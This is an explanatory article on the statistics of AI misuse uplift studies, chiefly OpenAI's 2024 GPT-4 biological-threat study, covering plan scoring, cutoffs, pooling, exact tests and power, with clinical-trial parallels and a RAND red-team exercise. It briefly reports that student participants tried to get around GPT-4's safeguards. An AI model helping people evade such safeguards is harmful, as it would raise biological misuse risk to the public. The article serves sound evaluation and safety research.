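# Turning expert plan scores into pass or fail: how cutoffs and pooling change the AI uplift a study reports

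## The 2024 OpenAI study and how its plans were scored

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use, usually the internet. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, known as arms. Both arms get the ordinary tools, but only one also gets the model, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Because the assignment is random, any other differences between the arms should be due to chance. A difference in results too large to explain by chance is then evidence that the model caused it.

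Uplift studies test people, whereas most tests of AI models are benchmarks, which test the model itself on a fixed set of questions. Uplift studies are fairly few and mostly small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were then running at least one, and discussed 16 studies with them. Six of the studies were mainly about biology, and seven tried in some way to assess how much a model could help an attacker. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

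Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because it suggests a gain, when a study can find no gain or find that people did worse with the model. Organisations also use the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting meanings, including a change in performance between two versions of a model, with no human participants. Here, uplift always refers to a comparison between people who have the model and people who don't.

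Researchers studying misuse can't ask participants to carry out the harmful act, so they ask for written plans and have experts score them. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports such a study of GPT-4, then the company's leading model. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", a test that would warn if a model made dangerous biological information easier to get than it already was on the internet. GPT-4 is long out of date, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) classed all three models in a new family as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk. The 2024 study is still useful for studying scoring methods, because OpenAI described its scoring in some detail and analysed the same scores in more than one way.

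### Who took part

OpenAI recruited an expert cohort of 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and a student cohort of 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned 25 people in each cohort to an internet-only arm and the other 25 to an arm with the internet and GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on the same five tasks, in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Half the participants in each cohort finished in a little over three hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks, one for each of five stages of the process that OpenAI was worried about.

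Experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while students used the standard version, which could refuse. An automated search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts', and OpenAI noticed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had planned, with a median age of 25. About half used language models every day, while very few experts did. A difference in uplift between the cohorts could therefore come from the people, the model or both. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts, which seems right.

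Participants in the model arms also didn't have to use GPT-4, and a small share never did. The study therefore measured the effect of having access to the model. The effect of using it might be larger, as OpenAI points out, though a real attacker could also choose not to use it.

### From a plan to a number

OpenAI compared the arms on five metrics. Three of them came from expert grading, each on a scale from 1 to 10:

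- Accuracy measured whether the plan contained all the key steps. A 10 stood for successful completion of the task.
- Completeness measured whether the plan contained the unwritten practical details that someone would need to carry out those steps.
- Innovation measured whether the participant had found a new approach to the task.

The other two were the time each task took and the participant's own rating of its difficulty, again from 1 to 10.

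Gryphon Scientific wrote a separate marking guide for every task, based on what an ideal answer would contain. One of its specialists scored the plans, a second outside expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then checked them again with an automated grader. The human graders were blinded to whether a plan's writer had used the model, which protects the comparison from a grader who expects AI-assisted plans to be better. Graders could still have guessed, because plans from the model arms tended to be longer and to contain more relevant detail. Confirming a colleague's score also differs from scoring the plan afresh, and only fresh scores allow a proper estimate of how often two experts disagree. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their proposed standard for reporting benchmark tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to publish that figure.

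The accuracy score depended on which steps a participant got right, as well as how many. If a participant missed an early step, the plan earned no points for later steps in the same category, because in practice the early failure would have stopped them from working. Suppose a category has four steps worth a point each. A plan that misses only the last step earns three points, while a plan that misses only the first earns nothing, even though both participants knew three of the four steps. The rule makes sense if the aim is to measure whether a plan would work. But it also means that one small piece of information about an early step can raise a score by several points, and that a one-point gain does not represent a fixed amount of added knowledge.

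### What the averages were

Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts with the internet alone, and the gain for students was 0.25 points. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI was cautious about completeness because a language model writes down everything it can, whereas someone searching the web may not record a detail they found, even if they think it is important. Innovation scores were low in every arm and showed no trend. GPT-4 did not make people faster or clearly change how hard they found the tasks.

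After OpenAI corrected for the number of tests, none of these differences was statistically significant. Its headline finding was that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. Further down, OpenAI interprets the same results to mean that the research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information" about biological threats. The two statements are compatible, but the first is more reassuring. Judging between them requires a few statistical terms.

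### The statistical terms

An ordinal score ranks things, but its steps may not be equal in size. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* gives the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which also runs from 1 to 10, as a standard example. A mineral with a higher number scratches one with a lower number, but the difference in hardness between 3 and 4 is not the same as between 9 and 10. OpenAI's accuracy score is ordinal too, partly because of the rule about missed steps. Ordinal scores should be averaged with care. In *Analysis of ordinal data in clinical and experimental studies*, Miot (2020) gives the example of a mean cancer stage of 2.5, a stage no patient has. He accepts that methods built on averages work tolerably well when the sample is large enough, the scale has five or more levels and the steps are roughly even. OpenAI's ten-point scale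 has enough levels, but it is doubtful that its steps are roughly even.

A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if the model made no difference. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define it as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, given that the hypothesis under test and all the other assumptions of the analysis are correct. Suppose six people write one plan each, three of them chosen at random to use a model, and those three get the three highest scores. There are 20 equally likely ways to choose three people out of six, and only one of them selects the three best scorers. If the model made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1 in 20, so the p-value is 0.05.

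Researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is at or below a limit they set beforehand, called alpha. The usual alpha is 0.05, so the six-person study would just qualify. But 0.05 is only a convention, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets alpha at 0.005 for new causal claims. The six-person study's p-value would be well above that limit.

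The p-value of 0.05 came from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the model arm did better. A two-sided test checks for a difference in either direction, so it also counts the draw in which the three model users come last. That makes the p-value 2 in 20, or 0.10, and the same six scores are no longer significant. Greenland and colleagues consider a one-sided test appropriate when the practical question has only one side, such as whether a new drug is at least as good as the old one. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which is reasonable for a tripwire because it only needs to detect whether a model makes people better at planning harm. One-sided tests also made significance easier to reach, but the differences were still not significant.

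To get p-values from its scores, OpenAI mainly used the t-test, which William Gosset, a chemist at the Guinness brewery, published in 1908 under the name "Student". As *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, explains, the test sets the difference between two group means against the spread of scores inside the groups. For two arms of *n* people each, with the same spread, the formula is

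t = (difference between the means) / (s × √(2/n))

where *s* is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far scores lie from their mean. Take a gain of 0.88 points on a single task, with 25 people in each arm. If the standard deviation is 1 point, *t* is about 3.1, well above the 1.7 or so that a one-sided test needs at an alpha of 0.05. If the standard deviation is 3 points, *t* is about 1.0 and the result is not significant. The gain is 0.88 in both cases.

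The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. It takes every pair of one person from each arm and counts how often the person with the model has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Two arms of 25 make 625 pairs, and if the model makes no difference, model users should win about half of them. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, stresses that the t-test and the Mann-Whitney test measure different things. The t-test checks whether the means are equal, while the Mann-Whitney test checks whether a random member of one group is likely to score above a random member of the other. The two tests can favor opposite arms. Suppose four people with the internet all score 5, while four people with the model score 4, 4, 4 and 10. The model arm has the higher mean, 5.5 against 5, but its members win only 4 of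 the 16 pairs. The single 10 may well be the most important score to anyone worried about misuse, but the Mann-Whitney test gives it no more weight than a 6. Fagerland recommends the test chiefly for ordinal data, so it seems to suit OpenAI's scale. OpenAI ran it as a check on its t-tests and again found nothing significant.

The last term is power, the chance that a test finds an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the effect is real, about 80 of 100 repetitions of a study with 80% power would give a significant result. Greenland and colleagues point out that two such studies of the same real effect will land on opposite sides of the significance line about one time in three. With OpenAI's 25 people per arm and a one-sided alpha of 0.05, a t-test has only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a true gain of half a standard deviation. The true gain must be about 0.7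 standard deviations for the test to reach 80% power, and any correction for multiple tests raises that figure. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. It had kept the sample small partly because of cost and time, and partly because every additional participant is one more person who has researched dangerous material.

When a study has low power, a non-significant result may not rule out a large effect. In the example with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a loss of about 0.8 points to a gain of about 2.6. A gain of 2.6 points on a ten-point scale would be more than mild. Greenland and colleagues write that small studies can leave even large effects "drowned in noise". The words "at most" in OpenAI's headline set an upper limit on the uplift, which has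 to come from the top of the confidence interval because a p-value above alpha cannot provide one.

### From 500 scores to one sentence

A hundred people doing five tasks each produce 500 accuracy scores, and an analyst has to make several decisions to turn those scores into a claim about uplift. The analyst can use the whole scale, which is a graded analysis, or dichotomize, which means replacing each score with a pass or a fail and comparing the pass rates of the two arms. Dichotomizing requires a cutoff, the lowest score that counts as a pass; OpenAI's main choice was 8. The analyst can also test each task separately or pool all five into one total or average. Each extra test adds another chance of a fluke result, so analysts who run many tests usually apply a correction. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, divides alpha by the number of tests, so with ten tests a p-value has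 to be 0.005 or lower, instead of 0.05, to count as significant.

An analyst who can use the full scale or any of the four cutoffs from 7 to 10, per task or pooled, with or without a correction for multiple comparisons, already has 20 ways to analyse accuracy in a single cohort. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* counts analytical choices among the "many hidden degrees of freedom" in such trials. Readers seldom learn how the results would have looked under other choices, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction. Critics soon disputed the headline, including Walsh (2024), who thought that even "at most a mild uplift" might overstate what the study had found.

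## Deciding whether pass or fail is the right question

OpenAI compared the arms' average accuracy scores and counted how many people in each arm scored at least 8. These comparisons measure different things, so using a model can change one result without changing the other.

### What a pass rate measures

Suppose each arm produces 25 plans for one task. In the internet-only arm, all 25 plans score 6. In the model arm, 20 plans score 5 and five score 10. The mean is 6 in both arms, but at a cutoff of 8, the pass rate is 0% in the internet-only arm and 20% in the model arm. The Mann-Whitney test favors the internet-only arm, whose plan scores higher in 500 of the 625 pairs.

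All three results are correct. In a mean, losses offset gains, so four people who each drop a point cancel out one person who gains four. Offsetting is reasonable when testing a drug, because the patients who get worse matter as much as those who get better. It is less reasonable for misuse, because the danger goes up if four would-be attackers write slightly worse plans and a fifth writes one that works.

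Different changes in individual scores can also produce the same mean gain. Suppose all 25 plans would score 5 without the model. The mean rises by one point if the model lifts every plan to 6, or if it lifts five plans to 10 and leaves the other 20 at 5. In the first case no plan reaches 8, so the pass rate stays at 0%. In the second the pass rate rises to 20%. The experts' gain of 0.88 points in OpenAI's study could mean that every plan improved by a little under a point, or that about one plan in six improved by five points and the rest not at all.

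### The case for a cutoff

On OpenAI's scale, only a 10 meant in principle that a plan would succeed, though the company thought that scores approaching 10 also "merit concern". A plan that improves from 2 to 3 would still fail. OpenAI wanted to know whether GPT-4 helped people complete more tasks at a worrying level, and it recognised that comparing mean scores couldn't show this. With a cutoff of 8, it found that more people passed with GPT-4 than without it on almost every task, although none of these differences was significant.

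A cutoff also suits the way harm would arise, because a single successful attack could do enormous damage and average plan quality is a poor guide to whether anyone will manage one. Gary Marcus (2024), an emeritus professor at New York University who criticised OpenAI's analysis, wrote that it would be huge "if even one malicious expert gets over the hump".

*Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2023), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), discusses a trial that averages a symptom's intensity over seven days. If the worst intensity matters most to patients, the FDA considers the case for using the average "very weak". By the same reasoning, an average over 25 plans is a weak summary if only the best few are dangerous. This only partly supports using pass or fail, because the worst intensity is still a score on the full scale.

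Some outcomes are pass or fail by nature. Senn (2003), in *Disappointing dichotomies*, gives the example of an infection that a drug either cures or doesn't. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, accept a cutoff if doctors use it to decide on hospital admission or surgery. A 10 on OpenAI's scale is arguably a natural cutoff, because OpenAI defined it as success. The case for an 8 is weaker. But on four of the five tasks very few people scored 9 or 10, so OpenAI learned little from counting only those plans.

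### The case against a cutoff

With a cutoff of 8, a 7 fails and an 8 passes, though they are only one point apart. A 1 gets the same result as a 7, and an 8 the same result as a 10, even though only the 10 meant success. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, make the same objection about medical measurements. They argue that people just either side of a cutoff appear very different when they are very similar, and that the variation within each group is lost. Snapinn and Jiang give the example of a diet trial that counts a loss of 5% of body weight as success. Losing 5.1% is practically the same as losing 4.9%, but the trial counts it as a success, the same as losing 20%, and counts 4.9% as a failure.

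A pass rate can therefore make a small gain look large or hide a large one. Suppose a plan needs a score of 8 to pass, and that without the model ten of 25 plans score 7 and the other 15 score 4. If the model adds one point to every plan, the pass rate rises from 0% to 40%. If all 25 plans instead score 4 without the model and it adds three points to each, the pass rate stays at 0%, even though every plan improved three times as much as in the first case.

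Random grading error has a similar effect near the cutoff. If 25 plans are equally good but the grader gives some a 7 and others an 8, a cutoff between those scores splits them into passes and failures. Converting scores to pass or fail also discards information, so a study usually needs more participants to detect the same effect.

A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a model, doesn't require yes-or-no data. Defenders of cutoffs sometimes justify them on the grounds that the final decision is yes or no anyway. A commenter on Erik's 2026 blog post *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* answered the medical version of this argument by pointing out that a coach who has to decide which runners go to the Olympics still times them with an ordinary stopwatch, not one that shows only "fast" or "slow".

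The most serious objection is that nobody knows how a cutoff on a plan score relates to real-world success. OpenAI wrote that it was unclear how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and that its tasks did not test whether anyone could carry out a plan. Marcus worries about the one expert who succeeds, but he also calls the cutoff arbitrary. He notes that a real group could take its time, work together and learn by trial and error, whereas OpenAI's participants worked alone for a few hours. A plan that scored 6 in the study might have reached 8 with another week's work.

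### How an early mistake pulls scores down

OpenAI's rule that a missed early step forfeits the later points in its category complicates both measures. Suppose a hypothetical task has ten steps in a single chain, each worth one point, and everyone in a group has an 80% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others. If every correct step earned its point, the average score would be 8. Under the rule, each person scores only the correct steps before their first mistake, and the average falls to 3.6. About half the group scores 2 or less, while 11% score a full 10. The mean describes few of these people well, since fewer than one in five scores 3 or 4.

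The table compares groups with different levels of knowledge, with and without the rule.

| Chance of getting each step right | Mean, every correct step counts | Mean, early mistakes forfeit later points | Share scoring 8 or more, every correct step counts | Share scoring 8 or more, early mistakes forfeit later points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 6.0 | 1.5 | 17% | 1.7% |
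| 80% | 8.0 | 3.6 | 68% | 17% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 5.9 | 93% | 43% |

Suppose a model raises the chance of getting each step right by ten percentage points. If every correct step counts, the mean score rises by one point, whatever the starting chance. Under the rule, a group that starts with a 50% chance on each step gains only half a point, and its pass rate rises by about one percentage point. In an arm of 25 people from this group, most likely nobody would pass even with the model. A group that starts at 80% gains 2.3 points, and its pass rate rises by 26 percentage points. The rule therefore makes gains smaller for people who know little and larger for people who know a lot. This could explain some of the difference between the experts' and the students' gains in OpenAI's study, although the effect there was probably milder than in the table because the rule applied only within categories.

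The rule does strengthen the case for counting high scores, because it makes them more meaningful. In the ten-step example, a plan scores an 8 only if its first eight steps are right, whereas without the rule any eight correct steps would be enough.

### The same dispute in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have argued about this choice for decades. They call a comparison of pass rates a responder analysis, because patients who reach the cutoff are counted as having responded to treatment. The practice is common. The statisticians Erik, Senn and Frank Harrell examined 21,435 randomized trials and found that 66% had a yes-or-no outcome. In many cases, Erik writes, researchers had created that outcome by applying a cutoff to a measurement.

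A responder analysis, which counts only the patients who improved by a meaningful amount, can still find a trivial difference significant. People favor these analyses because a large trial can detect an average improvement too small for any patient to care about. But Snapinn and Jiang show that the usual test of two response rates, like the usual test of two means, can only rule out a difference of zero. With 20,000 patients per arm, response rates of 20% and 21% are significantly different, however strict the definition of a response. If significantly more people had reached 8 with GPT-4, OpenAI would have known that the model raised the pass rate, but not that it raised it by enough to matter.

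If the scores in two groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a difference in means implies a difference in response rates, and vice versa. A responder analysis therefore tests the same hypothesis as a comparison of means, but with less power. Abugov, Clark and colleagues (2023) add in *Should responder analyses be conducted on continuous outcomes?* that when scores are tightly clustered, an unimportant difference in means can produce a large difference in response rates.

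Snapinn and Jiang also object to the word "responder", since it implies that the treatment caused the improvement. If 30% of patients respond to a drug and 30% respond to a placebo, the drug probably caused none of the responses. In *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, Liu, Senn and Howard (2025) simulate a trial in which an Alzheimer's drug gives every patient the same half-point benefit. A cutoff still divides the patients into those who got meaningfully worse and those who didn't, which makes it look as if the drug worked for some and failed for others. To find out who benefits, researchers would have to give the same patients both the drug and the placebo, more than once. The same limit applies to uplift studies. If five people pass with the model and two pass without it, the model may have greatly improved three plans or slightly improved all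 of them.

Snapinn and Jiang consider a case like the one with 25 plans, where two groups have the same mean but one has more spread and so more responders. They accept that a responder analysis would have more power than a comparison of means, but they find the result hard to interpret because the treatment seems to help some patients and harm others. Erik also accepts that a change in spread alone can change pass rates, and says it is partly a matter of opinion whether to call this a false positive. It may be one for a drug, but in a misuse study, a wider spread that puts more plans close to 10 is a real increase in risk.

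Snapinn and Jiang recommend that researchers first test whether there is an effect at all, usually on the original scale. Researchers can then judge whether it is large enough to matter from the difference in means and the response rates at several cutoffs. A stricter alternative is to test whether the gain exceeds the smallest one that would matter, but Snapinn and Jiang say that researchers rarely do this, probably because it reduces power.

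Senn calls "clinical relevance" a "mantra" that people use to justify bad habits. Doctors care about blood pressure because it predicts strokes and heart disease, and the exact reading predicts them better than a label of high or low. A plan score is also a stand-in for the outcome people care about. Counting the plans that score at least 8 gives a figure that resembles a success rate, but each score is still an expert's judgement of a document.

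Pain research offers a serious argument for pass or fail. Some researchers had argued that common arthritis treatments barely work, because on average they beat a placebo by only about 10 points on a 100-point pain scale. Moore, Moore and colleagues (2008), in *Numbers needed to treat calculated from responder rates give a better indication*, replied that few patients are average, since some get almost complete relief and others almost none. In a trial they reanalysed, a daily 60 mg dose of the painkiller etoricoxib beat the placebo by an average of 22 points. After six weeks, 49% of patients on that dose had at least 50% less pain, compared with 11% on the placebo. A follow-up, *Responder analysis for pain relief and numbers needed to treat*, says that average changes have "no easy resonance" outside a trial.

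Two of the 2008 paper's four authors had received money from drug companies, and Merck supplied the data. But Moore and colleagues avoided the usual weakness of a responder analysis by reporting ten cutoffs, from any relief to 90%. The 60 mg dose beat the placebo at every cutoff, so the finding doesn't depend on the 50% level, which they call arbitrary. Patients also know what it means to have half as much pain, whereas a score of 8 on a marking guide has no such plain meaning.

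The FDA now leans towards full scores. An earlier draft guidance, which Snapinn and Jiang quote, allowed responder analyses in some situations. In slides on its 2023 draft, the FDA says that scores at a fixed time are "generally preferred" to responder status.

### What would justify a cutoff

An analyst using a cutoff should check whether evidence links it to success outside the study. Training slides from C-Path (2013), a nonprofit that works on methods for drug development, say that researchers should set responder cutoffs empirically. One way is to compare the scores with an "anchor", an outside measure that is easier to interpret. For written plans, the anchor could be performance on a harmless laboratory task. If people whose plans score 8 complete the task much more often than people whose plans score 6 or 7, a cutoff of 8 has some support.

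An expert's opinion that a score of 8 is worrying is weaker evidence, because experts can be badly wrong about who will succeed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks, either with the internet alone or with AI models as well. Surveyed beforehand, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group did.

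The analyst should also ask whether a gain from 3 to 6 would matter. In the same trial, the pass-or-fail result showed no benefit from the models. But when Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, they found that for 21 of them, the share of people who completed the step was higher in the model arm. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to AI helped people get further. This analysis was exploratory and the benefit was modest. Still, they argue that people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually. If that also holds for written plans, a cutoff of 8 hides a gain that matters.

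Pass or fail is the right main outcome if a plan that scores 6 is as useless as one that scores 3, and if the person who wrote the 6 couldn't easily fix it. OpenAI had no evidence of either condition, and under its scoring rule, correcting one early mistake could raise a 6 to a much higher score. For OpenAI's data, the full scale is the better basis for the main comparison, and the number of high-scoring plans is worth reporting separately.

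## Choosing the cutoff

The number of high-scoring plans depends on where the analyst puts the cutoff, even when that number is only a secondary result. OpenAI treated a score of 8 as the level of increased concern in its main text and repeated the analysis at 7, 9 and 10 in an appendix.

### OpenAI's results at four cutoffs

At each cutoff, OpenAI counted how many of the 25 people in each arm passed each task on accuracy, and compared the arms with Barnard's exact test, a method for small counts. It also added up each person's passes over the five tasks and compared these totals between arms with a t-test and a Mann-Whitney test. A person with accuracy scores of 9, 8, 7, 4 and 3 has three passes at a cutoff of 7, two at 8, one at 9 and none at 10.

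At cutoffs of 7 and 8, more experts passed with GPT-4 than without it, but OpenAI found no significant difference on any single task or in the totals. It still described the effect on the totals as "moderately large". These statements are compatible because a moderately large effect can easily be too small to reach significance in a study of this size. With 25 people per arm and a one-sided alpha of 0.05, a t-test is significant only if the observed difference is at least 0.47 standard deviations.

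The analyses with cutoffs of 7 and 8 differ only in how they treat people who scored exactly 7, so their similar results are not two separate findings.

The analyses at cutoffs of 9 and 10 "did not yield useful information", as OpenAI puts it, because so few people scored that high on any task except ideation. The study was therefore least able to detect uplift at 10, the cutoff with the clearest meaning.

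### Testing one pass against four

Marcus copied out one pair of counts from OpenAI's tables, which were published as images. On the formulation task, at a cutoff of 8, one of 25 experts passed with the internet alone and four of 25 passed with GPT-4. Marcus read this as experts being four times as likely to succeed with GPT-4. The usual approximations behind a p-value are unreliable with counts this small. An exact test instead adds up the probabilities of the possible results directly.

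Fisher's exact test is the best known. It assumes that the model made no difference to anyone, so the five experts who passed would have passed in either arm, and only the random assignment decided how many of them had GPT-4. There are 2,118,760 equally likely ways to choose five people out of 50, and in 369,380 of them at least four of the five come from the model arm. The one-sided p-value is 369,380 / 2,118,760, or about 0.17, which means that if GPT-4 did nothing, a split at least this favorable to it would occur in about one in six studies.

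With one pass in the internet-only arm, the model arm needs six passes for Fisher's p-value to fall below 0.05. It needs ten for the p-value to fall below 0.005, the limit after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. At that limit, a rise from 4% to 36% would not be significant.

A real effect could therefore easily go undetected. If the true pass rates were 4% and 16%, Fisher's test with 25 people per arm would give a p-value below 0.05 in only about 22% of studies. A study would need roughly 90 people per arm for 80% power.

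Fisher's test is also coarse. If five people pass in total, the model arm can have zero to five of them, so the test has only six possible p-values. The lowest is 0.025, when all five had the model, and the next is 0.17. Because of such gaps, the test's actual false positive rate is often well below its nominal alpha.

Barnard's test, the one OpenAI used, doesn't treat the total of five passes as fixed. It assumes that everyone in both arms has the same unknown chance of passing, and that a repeat of the study could produce a different total. The calculation has three steps:

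1. List all 676 possible results, from no passes in either arm to 25 in both, and rank them by how strongly they favor the model. The usual ranking divides the difference in pass rates by its standard error.
2. Choose a value for the shared chance of passing, and add up the probabilities of every result that favors the model at least as strongly as the observed one.
3. Repeat this for all other values of the shared chance, and take the largest sum as the p-value.

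For one pass against four, the sum is about 0.110 if everyone has a 10% chance of passing. It peaks at about 0.117 when the chance is near 7%, so Barnard's one-sided p-value is about 0.12, compared with 0.17 for Fisher's test. For one pass against five, the p-values are about 0.055 with Barnard's test and 0.095 with Fisher's. With either test, the p-value first falls below 0.05 at one pass against six.

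Statisticians disagree about which test to prefer. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) compares the power of both kinds of test over 9,801 pairs of true rates and finds that tests of Barnard's kind do better. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) objects that a test that doesn't fix the total number of passes can't test whether the treatment made no difference to anyone. It adds that Barnard abandoned his test, and that people still use it because of "the impression that it is more powerful".

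The extra power depends on treating the participants as random draws from a larger population. OpenAI recruited its experts and then randomly assigned them to arms, and Fisher's test requires only the random assignment. Fisher's test is therefore the safer choice for an uplift study, though the two tests lead to the same conclusion on the formulation task.

The choice of test matters more when almost nobody passes. If nobody passes with the internet alone and three people pass with the model, Barnard's p-value is about 0.04 and Fisher's is 0.12, so only Barnard's is significant at 0.05. Three passes are weak evidence under either test. If only one or two people pass in total, neither test can reach 0.05, even if all of them had the model. At cutoffs of 9 and 10, OpenAI's study probably had about this few passes on most tasks.

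### How much information a cutoff keeps

How much information dichotomizing discards depends on how many people pass. There is a simple formula for this if the scores in both arms follow bell curves with the same spread and the model shifts everyone's score by the same small amount:

information kept = φ(z)² / (p(1 − p))

Here *p* is the pass rate in the internet-only arm, *z* is the distance from that arm's mean to the cutoff in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. If 10% pass, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and the curve's height there is 0.1755. The formula gives 0.1755² / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.34. The pass rates then carry 34% of the information in the full scores, so comparing pass rates among 100 people is about as informative as comparing full scores among 34.

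The formula compares the signal, which is the change in the pass rate, with the noise, which is the random variation in that rate. A small shift in scores changes the pass rate only by moving people from just below the cutoff to above it, and the height of the curve at the cutoff shows how many such people there are. If half the people pass without the model, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations raises the pass rate by about 4 percentage points. If only 4% pass, the same shift raises it by less than 1 point, because few people score near the cutoff. As the pass rate without the model drops from 50% to 4%, the signal falls by a factor of 4.6, while the noise falls by a factor of only 2.6.

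The table applies the formula to several pass rates and shows how each one changes if the model raises everyone's score by 0.4 standard deviations.

| Pass rate without the model | Information kept | People per arm needed to match 25 on the full scale | Pass rate with the model | Gain in percentage points | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 39 | 66% | 16 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 49% | 51 | 33% | 13 | 1.6 |
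| 10% | 34% | 73 | 19% | 9 | 1.9 |
| 4% | 19% | 129 | 9% | 5 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 7% | 348 | 3% | 2 | 2.7 |

The expert formulation task had one pass in 25, which corresponds to the 4% row. At that pass rate, the cutoff keeps 19% of the information, so 25 people per arm are equivalent to about five per arm scored on the full scale. Few researchers would draw conclusions from a non-significant result with five people per arm.

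The loss comes from the cutoff, because other methods that ignore the exact size of the scores keep much more information. Erik notes that under the same bell-curve assumption, the Mann-Whitney test keeps about 95% of the information that a t-test uses. A cutoff keeps at most 64%, when half the people pass.

Under the bell-curve model, a rise in the pass rate from 4% to 16% implies that scores rose by about 0.76 standard deviations. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided t-test on the full scores would detect a shift of that size about 84% of the time, compared with 22% for Fisher's test on the passes.

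Real trials show the pattern the formula predicts. In the 21,435 trials that Erik, Senn and Harrell examined, those with a yes-or-no outcome enrolled more people on average than those with a numerical one, yet they had larger standard errors and fewer significant results. The statisticians conclude that researchers recruit more people to make up for the lost information, but not enough. Trials with yes-or-no outcomes may also study different diseases and treatments, which could explain some of the difference.

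The same formula means that one cutoff can have different effects on different tasks. *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging* uses the formula's square root to correct results in a field where most tests record only success or failure, and notes that the loss depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the cutoff. A cutoff of 8 may pass roughly half of people on an easy task but almost nobody on a hard one. A model could therefore improve plans equally on both tasks and still produce a significant result only on the easy one, so this pattern doesn't show that the model helps more on the easy task.

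A cutoff may do better than the formula predicts if the formula's assumptions fail. A commenter on Erik's post considers two groups with practically the same mean, one with twice the other's standard deviation. If the cutoff is half the narrower group's standard deviation below the mean, 31% of the narrower group and 40% of the wider group fall below it. Comparing those shares with 80% power requires 443 people per group, while a t-test requires about 39 million because the means hardly differ.

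The same could happen with plan scores. If 4% of plans reached the cutoff without a model, and the model widened the spread of scores by half but left the mean unchanged, 12% would reach it with the model. OpenAI's scores also came in whole numbers, and its rule about missed early steps probably distorted their distribution. The figures in the table are therefore a guide to the size of the loss and would not match OpenAI's data exactly.

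### Why stricter cutoffs give larger ratios

The model has the same effect on everyone's score in every row of the table. The pass rate rises by about a third at a cutoff that half the people reach without the model, and more than doubles at a cutoff that only 4% reach without it. The same scores could therefore lead to a report that GPT-4 "more than doubled the number of dangerous plans" or a report that it "raised the pass rate by a third".

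The gain in percentage points moves the other way, falling from 16 points where half the people pass to 5 points where 4% do. Medical statisticians use tables of this kind to convert an average effect into numbers of patients. *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses* includes one for bad outcomes, such as depression. A treatment that improves scores by half a standard deviation prevents the outcome in 19 of every 100 patients if 50 would otherwise have it, but in only 6 if 10 would.

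A report should give both the ratio and the difference in percentage points, because each leaves out context that the other provides. It should also give the counts. The ratio alone doesn't show how rare passing was. The difference alone can make a rise from 1% to 3% look negligible, although a threefold rise in dangerous plans could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

A stricter cutoff tends to raise the ratio, but it also weakens the evidence for it because fewer experts pass. With one expert passing without the model and four passing with it, the ratio is 4. If one more had passed without the model, the ratio would have been 2, and if the one who did pass had scored a 7, it would have had no finite value. Either change could have come from the grader judging a single plan differently.

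### When nobody passes

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), an earlier study, shows the extreme case. It reports a red-team exercise, in which people play the part of attackers, run by the research organisation RAND. Walsh (2024) describes the design. RAND recruited 15 teams of three and gave each team one of four scenarios to plan for. All the teams had internet access, and in each scenario one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot. Outside evaluators scored the plans, and RAND found no significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot.

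The evaluators also judged that none of the plans was likely to succeed. If the cutoff had been "likely to succeed", both groups would have had a pass rate of 0%, and the p-value for the comparison would have been 1. A chatbot that turned hopeless plans into merely poor ones would have produced the same result as one that did nothing.

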